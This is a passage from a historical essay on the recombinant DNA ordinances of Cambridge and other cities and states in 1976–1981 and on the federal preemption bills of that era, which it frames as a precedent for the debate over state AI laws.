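# Local recombinant DNA laws of the late 1970s as a precedent for state AI laws

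## The Cambridge review board and the ordinance of 1977

In 1977 and 1978, several American cities and two states adopted laws to control the use of recombinant DNA, then a new laboratory technique. Congress debated a national law that would have overridden them but never passed one, so the episode now comes up in the debate over whether Congress should override state AI laws. The best known of these laws came from Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

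### The technique, the fear and the federal rules

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, usually to copy the result inside bacteria. In March 1977, Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), explained to a House subcommittee the two discoveries of the early 1970s that made this possible (House Committee on Science and Technology, *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research*, 1977). Certain enzymes cut DNA so that the ends will stick together again, and researchers had found ways to put the rejoined molecules back into a living bacterium. When the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign genes along with its own.

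The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, and much of the fear arose because this bacterium also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. One of his graduate students had become interested in copying the virus's genes inside *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object that this meant putting tumor virus genes into a bacterium that grows in people. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), by Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH during the controversy, recounts the call. No one had made a dangerous organism this way, but no one could rule it out, and Singer was still saying in 1977 that scientists could not describe the probability of harm or its precise nature.

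In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide whether to resume experiments they had voluntarily suspended. They agreed to resume, with stricter precautions for the kinds of experiments with higher estimated risk.

NIH, which paid for most American biomedical research, turned that approach into detailed rules, the NIH Guidelines, and released them on June 23, 1976. The Guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a maximum-security one. According to a footnote in *Current Opinion* (1976), by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People, a P3 laboratory needed controlled access, a biohazard sign and air pressure low enough to keep air from drifting out, while P4 added air locks, showers, changes of clothing and treatment of waste and exhaust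 air. Biological containment meant using a host that would probably die if it escaped. The level that mattered in Cambridge was EK2, which meant a weakened strain of *E. coli* that NIH had certified as unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

The Guidelines bound only research that received federal funds, and the penalty for breaking them was loss of that money. A drug company spending its own money could ignore them. Singer, who had helped organize Asilomar and defended the Guidelines, told Congress of an "urgent need" to extend them enforceably to privately funded research, and added that NIH had no authority to do so.

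### What authority a city had

American states have a general authority to protect public health and safety, called the police power, and cities exercise it under state law. This authority was broad in Massachusetts. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of recombinant DNA regulation around Boston, notes that local health authorities there could "remove or prevent" nuisances and causes of sickness. A city that judged a laboratory technique hazardous could therefore restrict it for everyone within the city limits, regardless of who funded the work.

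The most important limit on this authority here is preemption, which means that a valid federal law can displace state and local law on the same subject. How much it displaces depends on how Congress writes it. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states and cities be stricter, while a federal ceiling does not let them be stricter. When bills came before Congress, Alfred Vellucci, who had been mayor of Cambridge during the 1976 dispute, wanted what amounted to a floor. According to The Harvard Crimson, he planned a trip to Washington to ask for more room for localities that wanted stricter rules.

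In 1976 no federal statute on recombinant DNA existed that could preempt local law. The extent of municipal power was still uncertain, and the authorities in Boston and neighboring Somerville later wondered whether they had a legal basis to act. A Massachusetts case of the mid-1980s settled part of the question. Arthur D. Little, a Cambridge consulting firm, sued over a local ban on toxic chemicals that it was studying for the Department of Defense. The state's highest court upheld the ban, holding that federal legislation did not preempt the stricter local health rule.

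### Harvard's laboratory and the hearings

The Cambridge dispute began with a plan to renovate part of a Harvard laboratory building. Mark Ptashne, a molecular biologist at the university, wanted to convert two rooms of the Biological Laboratories into a P3 facility, and NIH provided $500,000 for the work, according to *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber, 2025), a study of the oral histories of the controversy. Harvard announced a public meeting on the renovation in the classified pages of the *Cambridge Chronicle* on February 19, 1976. The notice listed research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came to the meeting.

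The plan's serious opponents within Harvard included the biologist Ruth Hubbard and her husband, George Wald, a Nobel laureate. Worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to a meeting of the Harvard committee that was reviewing the project. On June 8 the *Boston Phoenix*, an alternative weekly, ran a cover story headlined "Biohazards at Harvard." According to the article, the city manager saw no need for the city to step in because no one had raised a health issue about the facility. One of Vellucci's secretaries noticed the article and brought it to him.

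Vellucci had long picked fights with Harvard, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking, but his part in the episode also reflected the concerns of the people he represented. Residents of industrial East Cambridge lived close to their work and had long complained that others decided where to put worksites without regard to their health. Scheffler argues that Vellucci's lasting contribution was to turn recombinant DNA into a question of municipal public health. Scientists had discussed it as a possible danger to the world at large or to laboratory workers. Vellucci asked about the sewers, and about why a crowded city was a better place for the work than a maximum-security laboratory in empty country. Treating the risk as one to the neighbors of a particular building brought it under the police power.

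The council held its first hearing on June 23, the day NIH released the Guidelines, and Singer brought a copy. Vellucci demanded to know whether the scientists could guarantee "zero risk." Ptashne answered that no recombinant DNA experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism, and a councillor, David Clem, asked what he would do if one did. The transcript excerpts in Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), a podcast from the Science History Institute, suggest that Clem's challenge was more searching than Vellucci's. Clem had decided that he could not judge the scientific risk, so he looked at who had written the rules. He told Singer that people with a vested interest in an activity should not regulate it. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist, compared the Guidelines to tobacco safety rules written by the tobacco industry.

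Vellucci proposed a ban of at least two years on all recombinant DNA work in the city. Ptashne replied that this would stop virtually every experiment in Harvard's biochemistry department, including many that no one had ever called dangerous. Berg (1976), one of the scientists who had first warned about the research, wrote to the mayor and council on July 2 to stress its potential benefits. Science for the People, which was among the critics, objected that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers on both sides.

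At the second hearing, on July 7, the council voted 5 to 4 for a shorter and looser measure, a three-month "good faith" moratorium. Accounts of its scope conflict. Scheffler, Leber and The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* all describe a halt to all recombinant DNA research. Science for the People, writing within weeks of the vote, limited it to P3 and P4 experiments and complained that lower-level work continued at Harvard and MIT. The narrower version is much more likely. The group wanted all the research stopped and had no reason to understate what the council had done, and Time's *Doomsday*, from 1977, also reports that the two universities agreed, at the council's request, to a moratorium on P3 research.

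Sources give the length of the pause as three, six, or seven months, mostly because their writers stopped counting at different points. The council unanimously added three months in early autumn. Strike reports in *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research* that Daniel Hayes, a former mayor who by then spoke for the city's review panel, called that extension "mutually-agreed upon" with the university scientists. In January 1977 the council added another 30 days, which extended the pause until the ordinance passed. Because the universities cooperated throughout, nobody tested whether the city could have forced them to stop.

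### The Review Board

Along with the moratorium, the council asked for a panel, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, to study the hazards. The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members and explained his reasoning in a letter dated August 6 (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the first two groups to spend their time trying to sway the third. He also rejected a panel of scientists. The issue was before the city because scientists disagreed, and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without "preconceived views." He therefore chose residents who had no stake in the research.

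Sullivan named nine people, whom Cramer lists in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*. Francis Comunale, the city's health commissioner, was to be chairman. The other members were Hayes, a businessman and former mayor; Cornelia Wheeler, a former councillor; Mary Nicoloro, of a neighborhood citizens' committee; Sister Mary Lucille Banach, secretary to a hospital's board of directors; William LeMessurier, a structural engineer; John Brusch, a physician specializing in infectious diseases; Constance Hughes, a public health nurse and social worker; and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught at Tufts University and later wrote a history of the controversy. It was a lay panel in the sense that none of its members did recombinant DNA research, but they were hardly a random sample of the city's residents.

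Leber counts nine members on the board, Time counts eight, and Distillations counts seven. The first two figures are compatible, but nothing in the city's own list supports seven. According to *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an article that includes comments by Krimsky, Comunale gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. Hayes took over as chairman, and the board was left with eight voting members, four women and four men.

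Sullivan gave the Board the narrow task of considering whether P3 research in Cambridge "may have any adverse effect on public health within the City." It could hire consultants with his approval, and it could obtain laboratory plans and reports from the biohazards committees at Harvard and MIT, which reviewed recombinant DNA work internally. The Board was supposed to finish in two months but took more than four. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, then deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Witnesses ranged from NIH officials to laboratory technicians. The members thought of themselves as a kind of citizens' court and wanted proof of safety for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt."

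No witness could meet that standard literally, because the central facts were unknown, but the members could see what kind of support each claim had. Krimsky wrote afterward that many assurances of safety rested on analogy and on deductions from evolutionary theory, with little hard data, and that some members doubted whether the results of tests under ideal conditions would apply in a working laboratory. This partly explains why the Board found no case for a ban but did not consider the Guidelines sufficient.

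The review board's report went to the health commissioner on December 21, 1976, and reached the city council on January 5, 1977. The members unanimously recommended letting P3 research proceed under the NIH Guidelines with extra safeguards. They left aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as outside their charge, but insisted that decisions about hazardous research "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment." They also asked the federal government to extend the Guidelines to industry, keep a registry of workers in recombinant DNA laboratories, and pay for health monitoring.

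Both sides praised the Board. Wald, who wanted the research moved out of the city, credited it with "sober judgement," and Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biochemist who had debated him in public, was also impressed, Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually*. Singer said that its report ought to quiet doubts about whether lay people could handle technical questions. Leber warns that later writers inflated the episode into a myth of public participation, and that Krimsky, whose history did much to establish the story, was a member of the panel he was describing. The warning is fair, but Wald and Meselson, who agreed on little else, praised the Board in the week of its report, before any such myth existed.

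### Ordinance 874

The council voted on February 7, 1977. Vellucci first offered an amendment to ban the research completely. According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, the amendment failed, and he then joined the other eight councillors in approving the Board's recommendations but filed an affidavit to record his opposition. The official text records nine votes in favor, none against and no absences. Park and Thacher report that an indefinite ban on P3 and P4 work lost by 6 to 5, but the council had only nine members. Ackermann, who had steered the measure through, thought a ban would be useless because scientists would do the work "in their basements in Belmont," a nearby suburb.

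The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), number 874, begins with its most important provision, which required all recombinant DNA experiments in the city to conform strictly to the NIH Guidelines, including any later amendments, and to any further rules from the city's health commissioner. This closed the gap in federal regulation within the city by turning a condition of federal grants into a law for everyone, including private companies that had never applied for a grant.

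Most of the requirements that followed came from the Board's report. Each institution had to write a manual of its procedures, submit it to the city and train all laboratory staff in safety. NIH already required institutions to have a biohazards committee. Cambridge wanted those committees to draw on several disciplines, represent the technicians and include at least one community member with no tie to the institution. A city health board would approve the community member.

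The Board also added technical requirements. Any experiment at P3 needed a host of at least EK2 grade, even where NIH would have accepted an ordinary strain. When the Board reported, Hayes explained that members expected NIH might move some experiments from P4 down to P3, and they wanted one more precaution in place if it did, "at not much trouble to the researcher." Meselson thought this excessive, and his only reservation about the report was that its precautions would have been adequate even for P4 work. Laboratories also had to check the purity of their bacterial strains and test the organisms they made for resistance to common antibiotics.

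The health rules included requirements that no institution could be sure of meeting. Institutions had to make every good-faith attempt, within the limits of available technology, to find out whether the host organism was surviving in their workers, including by monitoring the workers' intestinal bacteria. They also had to investigate any unusual illness among workers and report it in detail to the health commissioner. P2 and P3 premises had to be free of rodents and insects, a potentially difficult requirement for Harvard, whose Biological Laboratories Wald had described as infested with ants that no one could eradicate.

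To oversee all this, the ordinance created a Cambridge Biohazards Committee of health officials and at least three members appointed by the city manager. The committee would review every research proposal, visit laboratories and set up a way for people inside them to report violations. Each day of violation carried a separate fine of $200, trivial for Harvard, but the health commissioner could also close the laboratory. In December 1977 the committee was still taking advice from former Review Board members on how to monitor the research (Dahl, 1977, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*). A year later the city accidentally repealed the ordinance, and it corrected the error with a revised version in 1981.

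The last substantive clause prohibited any experiment that the Guidelines classed as more hazardous than P3 plus EK2, which ruled out all P4 work. It also required the city committee to review and approve any experiment that NIH moved to a lower containment level than the June 1976 Guidelines specified.

To illustrate the second rule, suppose the 1976 Guidelines put an experiment at P3 with an EK2 host. A Cambridge laboratory may carry it out once the city committee has reviewed the proposal. Two years later, NIH concludes that the risk is smaller than it had thought and moves the experiment to P2. A university in a city with no ordinance can shift the work to a P2 laboratory as soon as the new Guidelines take effect, but researchers in Cambridge must first go back to the committee for approval.

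If NIH had instead moved the experiment up to P4, it would have become illegal in Cambridge at once, because the ordinance automatically adopted amendments to the Guidelines. Stricter federal rules thus took effect without any action by the city, but the committee could hold back looser ones. NIH later relaxed the Guidelines so much that Harvard never used its new laboratory for P3 experiments, according to Leber.

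Accounts differ on how strict the ordinance was. Time called its standards "only slightly more strict" than NIH's, while Park and Thacher called the Board's requirements significantly stricter. Time's description was more accurate for most experiments, since a laboratory that already followed the Guidelines faced mainly extra paperwork, monitoring and a second review. For the highest-risk work, the EK2 rule and the ban determined whether an experiment could be done in Cambridge at all.

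David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist at MIT, wrote to the university's provost after the ordinance passed to complain that Cambridge now forbade research he wanted to do that was "legal by NIH" standards. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. MIT already had a P3 laboratory, so the ordinance was the obstacle for Baltimore. Harvard's would not be ready until May or June, so its biologists would have had to look for lab space elsewhere even without the ordinance.

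Melvin Chalfen, the new health commissioner, acknowledged that, as far as he knew, "no other locality in the country (or the world)" had such prohibitions, and that many Cambridge biologists felt "severely handicapped" against colleagues elsewhere. He was unmoved, writing that if sufficiently safe organisms did not yet exist, that seemed "a motivation to create them." His reply answered part of the complaint better than the rest. Certified hosts were scarce everywhere in early 1977, and Singer told Congress that some experiments allowed by the Guidelines were waiting for them, so Cambridge did not cause all of the delay. But where NIH would have accepted an ordinary strain at P3, a scientist in another city could start work immediately, while one in Cambridge had to wait for a weakened strain.

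## How other cities and states followed, and how companies responded

Cambridge was not the only city to regulate recombinant DNA, and Scheffler notes that Ann Arbor, home of the University of Michigan, debated it earlier. The university allowed the research after debating it, and the city tentatively decided against restrictions, as Becker reported in *Law vs. Science* (1977). Bloomington, Indiana, made the same choice. In San Diego, a mayoral committee endorsed the NIH Guidelines with minor qualifications but told the University of California campus there not to conduct P4 experiments. New Jersey's attorney general considered regulations but thought that excessive ones would only drive the research underground.

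Other places went further. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1981 report to Congress, *Impacts of Applied Genetics*, lists local measures in Berkeley and Emeryville, California; Princeton, New Jersey; and Amherst, Massachusetts, and state laws in Maryland and New York.

### What the laws required

Maryland acted first, when its governor signed the General Assembly's *Recombinant DNA Research* act on May 26, 1977. The act took effect on July 1. According to its preamble, laboratories without federal grants were "under no compulsion to meet even the most minimal safety standards." The act required all researchers in the state to follow the Guidelines, and it added licenses, registration of each project and state inspections. The preamble only recommended registration for federal laboratories, although Fort Detrick in Maryland had one of the few laboratories in the country that met the P4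 standard.

Maryland made the NIH Guidelines state law and also required a license for recombinant DNA research. The Maryland General Assembly (1977) set a civil penalty of up to $1,000 a day for anyone who willfully did the research without one. Berger, in *Government Regulation of the Pursuit of Knowledge*, wrote that Maryland "merely adopted the NIH Guidelines as state law," which is a fair description of the safety rules but leaves out the licensing system and its penalties. The act was to end after five years, or as soon as Congress passed a law on DNA research. Congress never did, so the act was due to expire in mid-1982.

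Berkeley's council approved its ordinance 9–0 on September 13, 1977, and it took effect on October 21. The City of Berkeley's *Ordinance No. 5010-N.S* applied to "all persons and institutions," which on its face included the University of California, although the Office of Technology Assessment describes it as a rule for private research. It also required a permit for anyone working with an organism or infectious agent that could harm residents or the environment, even if the work involved no gene splicing and the NIH Guidelines did not cover it.

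Berkeley's elected council issued the permits itself, for no more than a year at a time. Applicants had to describe every organism and hazard and name everyone the work might endanger. Berkeley copied the safety conditions, including the EK2 rule and the health monitoring, almost word for word from Cambridge. It left out Cambridge's ban on P4 work and its second local review for experiments that NIH moved to a lower containment level. The city manager was to seek technical help from the biohazards committee of the University of California, the city's most prominent research institution.

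New York needed two attempts to pass a law. The attorney general's office held a hearing in October 1976 and then proposed a bill to license both experiments and production. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it on August 5, 1977, after strong lobbying by academic scientists. Berger, who had helped write the attorney general's report, names the American Association of University Professors and several medical research institutions among the opponents.

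A second New York bill became law in 1978. In explaining its reasons, the legislature mentioned universities, hospitals and industrial facilities, and anticipated that industry would mass-produce recombinant organisms (New York State Senate, *Section 3220 Findings*). Anyone doing recombinant DNA work needed a certificate from the state health commissioner or had to work under someone who held one. The commissioner had to issue rules substantially equivalent to the NIH Guidelines and revise them whenever NIH revised its own (New York State Senate, *Section 3222 Certification*). The commissioner also had to set requirements for training, health monitoring, institutional committees and progress reports.

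The Office of Technology Assessment says only that Emeryville, Princeton and Amherst passed "similar ordinances or resolutions" to Berkeley's. It gives no dates or penalties and does not say which measures were resolutions, which may not have been binding. Amherst had first considered a ban. *Amherst to Consider Ban on DNA* (The Harvard Crimson, 1977) reports that Paul Newlin, a University of Massachusetts student, put a ban on research "that would produce a novel organism" on the agenda of the next town meeting. The town apparently passed a weaker measure, since the federal report groups it with those that required laboratories to follow the Guidelines.

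| Place | Start | Who it covered | Added to the NIH Guidelines | Enforcement | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | July 1, 1977 | All researchers | License, project registration, inspections | State; loss of license, up to $1,000 a day for unlicensed work | Five years, or until a federal law |
| Berkeley | October 21, 1977 | All persons and institutions | Permit ($100), EK2 host at P3, strain tests, health monitoring | Council and health department; loss of permit, municipal code penalties | No expiry date |
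| New York | Law 1978; rules February 22, 1979 | All, including industry | Certificate, training, health monitoring, progress reports | Health commissioner; suspension or loss of certificate | Still in the code in 2026 |
| Emeryville, Princeton, Amherst | By April 1981 | Private research | No details in the federal report | No details in the federal report | No details in the federal report |

### How far the laws conflicted

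The Office of Technology Assessment set out the main argument against local regulation, that it would produce a "random patchwork of confusing and conflicting controls." The laws differed, but obeying one seldom meant breaking another.

A drug company that wanted to run the same P3 experiment in Cambridge, Berkeley, Maryland and New York could have met the main safety requirements of all four places with one laboratory protocol, by using an EK2 host and monitoring its workers' health everywhere. Cambridge and Berkeley required an EK2 host, while the two states followed NIH, which sometimes accepted an ordinary strain. The company would still have needed a committee review in Cambridge, a council permit in Berkeley, a license in Maryland and a certificate in New York. These separate approvals were a real burden, but they duplicated work rather than imposing conflicting requirements. P4 work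 was the clearest exception, because Cambridge banned it.

No laboratory in Maryland or New York had to satisfy both a state recombinant DNA law and a local one, because none of the cities and towns on the federal list was in either state. New York's statute now forbids local governments to regulate recombinant DNA. That clause predates 2010, when the legislature renumbered it, according to FindLaw's *Public Health Law*, but it may not date from 1978.

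Revisions to the Guidelines caused more trouble than the original texts. In December 1978 NIH exempted several classes of experiment, but New York's new law had no provision for exemptions, so read literally it required a full certificate for work that NIH no longer regulated. Axelrod (1979) explained the health department's workaround in a memorandum to institutions. Until the legislature could amend the law, a laboratory doing only exempt work could get a limited certificate by promising in writing to do nothing else. Institutions that had already registered a project with NIH could submit copies of the registration papers with a list of their biosafety committee's members. Work that met the latest Guidelines would count as complying with state rules, even before the state updated them.

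Cambridge eventually found a simpler solution. In the version of the *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* published by the Cambridge Public Health Department (2022), a federal amendment to the NIH Guidelines counts as approved if the city's health commissioner does not act on it within sixty days. If NIH ever abolishes the Guidelines, their last version stays in force in Cambridge.

Nobody tested the early laws very hard, and in 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment found "little activity under the existing laws" and little if any effort to pass new ones. The second finding was already out of date in Massachusetts, where the arrival of companies was prompting a new round of local laws.

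### Companies in California

A new company could leave a city whose rules it disliked more easily than a university could. Cetus, a Berkeley biotechnology firm, expected regulation there and put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighboring Emeryville. Emeryville then passed its own rules. Scheffler, citing a 1982 survey of the laws by Sheldon Krimsky, Anne Baeck and John Bolduc, reports that Cetus stayed, hoping the city would not enforce them. There was little activity under the laws, which suggests that this hope was reasonable.

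Genentech, which became one of the best-known biotechnology firms, chose to locate in industrial South San Francisco. Its general counsel later recalled that the company had worried about demands for regulation elsewhere, because "people were marching in Berkeley chanting 'we shall not be cloned.'" In 1982 a Genentech attorney told the *New York Times* that "Draconian regulatory measures" did not serve the industry's purpose. The newspaper attributed the industry's rapid early growth in California to rules less stringent than those in Massachusetts towns.

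That explanation needs some qualification, since Berkeley had copied most of Cambridge's safety conditions and added a yearly permit. But California companies could choose nearby towns with weaker rules or none. A 1988 study by Maria Rea and Suzanne Scotchmer found that the state's firms favored places that were lenient or indifferent.

### Biogen and the repealed ordinance

Biogen avoided local rules on a larger scale from the start. Scientists from several countries, including some from Harvard and MIT, founded the company in Geneva in 1978. They planned laboratories in different countries partly so that no one city or nation could hold up the work. Walter Gilbert, a founder who taught at Harvard, feared that the Cambridge rules would delay his laboratory, and used the company's connections to run important gene cloning experiments at Porton Down, the British biological warfare center.

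In January 1980 Biogen decided to open a laboratory in the United States. One investor warned that Cambridge's biohazards committee would limit the company's work there and suggested neighboring cities. Biogen told the committee that Cambridge was "only a preference," but internal documents that Scheffler found show a stronger commitment. The American members of Biogen's scientific board considered closeness to Harvard or MIT "of key importance for the performance of the lab." The company's vice president for finance had found no suitable site in Somerville, and officials in nearby Malden had raised concerns. Cambridge was stricter, but "the battle […] has been fought" there, while "there is uncertainty in surrounding communities."

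Biogen's inquiry revealed that Cambridge no longer had a recombinant DNA ordinance in force, because the city had accidentally repealed it with another ordinance in 1978. The biohazards committee had also lost so many members that its chair reported in 1979 that it could not lawfully enforce anything. Harvard and MIT still had to follow the NIH Guidelines, but a company without federal money did not.

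Biogen helped the city write a replacement for the repealed law rather than take advantage of the repeal. The council revived the panel that had drafted the 1977 ordinance and asked it to study manufacturing, as McKibben reported in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (1980). Academic experiments generally used less than 10 liters of bacterial culture. A pilot plant needed at least ten times as much, and full production needed thousands of liters, so waste disposal became a much bigger issue.

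At the hearings, Alfred Vellucci asked whether Biogen would dump its waste in the sewers. The panel learned that many buildings near the site used leaking wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, and no one could yet say whether the laboratory would connect to them. Biogen agreed to sterilize its waste before releasing it. The company also accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees, but it objected to a full annual permit review because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building and did not want the city to be able to withdraw permission each year.

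The council passed the revised ordinance in April 1981 by 8 votes to 1, with Vellucci opposed. The ordinance created a separate process for large-scale work and replaced the proposed annual permit review with an annual inspection. The most important amendment made companies share the cost of enforcement staff, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Councillor Sandra Graham asked, "Why should we pay for the profits of private industry?" Biogen's president said the ordinance held "no surprises."

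The new arrangement was soon tested. On June 4, 1982, while Biogen was seeking approval for a pilot plant, a technician at its Cambridge laboratory poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company's president sampled water from nearby sewer drains and answered questions from city officials. The plant still opened in 1983. Vellucci, who by then supported the industry, joked at the ribbon-cutting that Biogen's treasurer was on the way to city offices with the tax payments.

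### The Genetics Institute in Somerville and Boston

Mark Ptashne, whose plans for a Harvard laboratory had set off the 1976 dispute, founded the Genetics Institute with private money after a proposal for Harvard to invest in it fell through. Its founders wanted a site within about 15 minutes of the university by public transportation. In late 1980 they chose a former silversmithing building in Somerville, which had no recombinant DNA rules because it had no academic laboratories doing recombinant DNA research.

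The company handled the approach badly. It told the city that "left wing radicals" and self-interested politicians had invented the early fears, and Ptashne offered to swallow anything the laboratory made. About 200 residents came to a hearing in January 1981. The Harvard Crimson's *Somerville Officials Debate DNA Law* reported that officials then circulated a draft ordinance modeled on those of Cambridge and Waltham but stricter, banning P3 as well as P4 work. The company gave up on the site.

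The Genetics Institute turned next to Boston, which also had no rules, and tried to lease space from a hospital beside the working-class neighborhood of Mission Hill. Residents there had spent years fighting a diesel power plant for the nearby medical complex, and flyers soon linked the two projects. Raymond Flynn, a city councillor, proposed a recombinant DNA ordinance, and a residents' group wanted sewer monitoring at every laboratory and no commercial work until companies had fully complied. After Boston's biomedical researchers lobbied the city, it adopted rules closer to the Cambridge ordinance of 1981. The company opened a laboratory in Boston, but the building had no room for manufacturing, and in 1982 the company moved to Cambridge.

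### Did local rules help the industry grow?

Scheffler argues that stable local rules helped anchor the biotechnology industry around Boston, and credits Nichola Lowe and Maryann Feldman with a similar argument in 2008. In this view, companies could plan around strict requirements more easily than around the possibility of a public fight. A company that had met the requirements in Cambridge could build with less fear that neighbors or politicians would stop the project later.

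The need for financing made local approval more important to companies. Laboratory space could cost four times as much as ordinary office space and was hard to convert to other uses. Venture investors preferred to pay for scientists, so companies looked to banks for construction loans. These companies had large losses and few assets for a bank to seize, and public opposition could delay a project and put the loan at risk. According to Scheffler, lenders and landlords asked the Cambridge Biohazards Committee for proof that a company had passed the city's review. The committee could work quickly to meet a company's schedule. In December 1985, Repligen asked for approval of its new laboratory before January 23, the date in its business plan, and the committee scheduled the final inspection for January 21.

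Closeness to Harvard and MIT is a strong rival explanation. Biogen's scientists said that their need to be near the universities "for all intents and purposes, requires a Cambridge location," and the Genetics Institute set its own travel limit. But Somerville and parts of Boston were also close, so distance alone does not explain why both companies ended up in Cambridge. Biogen's own papers cite the settled rules as an advantage over neighboring cities. The Genetics Institute is weaker evidence that the rules drew companies. Its chief executive recalled the Boston dispute as a reminder of how much municipal regulation mattered, but Boston had rules much like Cambridge's by the time the company left, and the need for manufacturing space is enough to explain the move.

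California's growth is harder to reconcile with a broad version of the claim. Genentech and Cetus looked for places with few or no rules, and the industry around them flourished, so an ordinance was clearly not necessary. California's growth is consistent with a narrower version, in which rules help where a public dispute has already begun or seems likely. Genentech could avoid the dispute by choosing South San Francisco, but a company that had to be near Harvard had fewer places to go, and an existing ordinance there could be better than none.

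The early restrictions also disrupted research, and later growth does not make up for that. Many Harvard professors believed that the 1976 research moratorium slowed their work while scientists elsewhere made significant discoveries, The Harvard Crimson reported, and Gilbert took experiments to Britain. Companies also had reservations about regulation, even though they supported it. In a 1990 survey, two-thirds of firms worried that local rules would be an obstacle. The survey report, which the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council and state development agencies had commissioned, nevertheless praised Cambridge because companies trusted that its rules "would not change precipitously."

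City officials have cited the number of companies as a sign of success. In *Local recombinant DNA ordinance* (2000), Lipson and Chalfen counted more than 40 firms doing recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, and Lipson later told Cambridge Day, a local news outlet, that 130 biotechnology companies held permits there. Both men had worked for the city's health department, and Melvin Chalfen was the commissioner who had dismissed the biologists' complaints in 1977. Their figures show that strict local rules did not keep the industry out, but we can't tell from them how many companies would have come without the rules.

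From the early 1990s, the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, an industry group, promoted a model ordinance for other towns. It borrowed heavily from Cambridge's ordinance and put the local board of health in charge of approvals, so that companies would not have to win support at a public hearing. Kotval, Comeau and Moriarty, at a University of Massachusetts center for economic development, also drafted a recombinant DNA regulation, with provisions for permits, environmental surveillance and penalties. In 2009 the council began rating towns from bronze to platinum on how ready they were for biotechnology, and the clearest way to reach platinum was to pass an ordinance like Cambridge's.

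By 2024, according to Scheffler, ninety communities in the Boston area had recombinant DNA regulations, many of them tied to the federal NIH Guidelines. The Arlington Board of Health's *Biosafety and Recombinant DNA Regulations* (2012) require strict conformity with the current Guidelines, while the Lancaster Board of Health (2016) adopted the Guidelines but gave its own rules priority where they differ. The number of communities is some evidence that companies had learned to work under local regulation, and that their own trade group preferred a familiar ordinance to none. It is poor evidence that regulation created the industry, because many of these towns wrote their rules after the industry was established and in the hope of attracting it.

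## Why Congress did not override the local laws

By early 1977 most people in the dispute, including most scientists, agreed that the NIH Guidelines should bind private companies as well as researchers with federal grants. They disagreed about how a national law should treat Cambridge and other places that wanted stricter rules. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on the subject between 1976 and 1979, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, but none became law.

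### The interagency committee and S. 1217

The administration's plan came from a committee of federal agencies chaired by Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH. In November 1976 the committee began looking for an existing law that could regulate recombinant DNA work. It considered section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, which allows the government to make rules against the spread of communicable disease. Fredrickson (1977) told the Senate in *Summary Statement* that the committee had decided no existing law, or combination of laws, clearly covered all such work. The committee therefore asked for a new law.

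Fredrickson had presented the proposals to the House at a hearing on March 17, 1977 (House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment, *Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232*, 1977). Under them, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), NIH's parent department, would license laboratories and register every project. The rules would cover production as well as research, because it was hard to say where research ended and pilot manufacturing began. A single set of national standards would preempt state and local law. If a state passed a law identical to the federal one, HEW could use the state's resources to help enforce it.

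The committee rejected a proposal to make laboratories liable for any harm they caused, even without fault, which came from an earlier bill by Senator Dale Bumpers and Representative Richard Ottinger. Fredrickson said that under such a rule institutions might be unable to get insurance and might have to stop their research.

Joseph Califano, the secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, proposed federal minimum standards instead of the committee's strict preemption rule. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts introduced the administration's bill as S. 1217 on April 1. It would have made the NIH Guidelines the interim national standard, with whatever changes the secretary found necessary. Laboratories would have needed a license, which lasted up to three years, and could have worked only on registered projects. Violations would have carried civil penalties of up to $5,000 a day, and a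 willful violation could have meant a year in prison. The law would have expired after five years.

Section 10 of the bill prohibited any state or local requirement "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. But a state or city could apply for an exemption, which the secretary would grant if the local rule was at least as strict as the federal one, so the section effectively set a minimum standard. The secretary could not withdraw the exemption as long as the local rule and its enforcement stayed the same.

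This two-part structure probably explains why later descriptions of the administration's bill conflict. The National Library of Medicine describes the first bill, drafted by Fredrickson's staff, as intended mainly to preempt local regulation. A White House adviser told The Harvard Crimson in 1978 that the administration's original bill had contained no federal override. S. 1217 did contain an override, but any city with a stricter rule could obtain an exemption.

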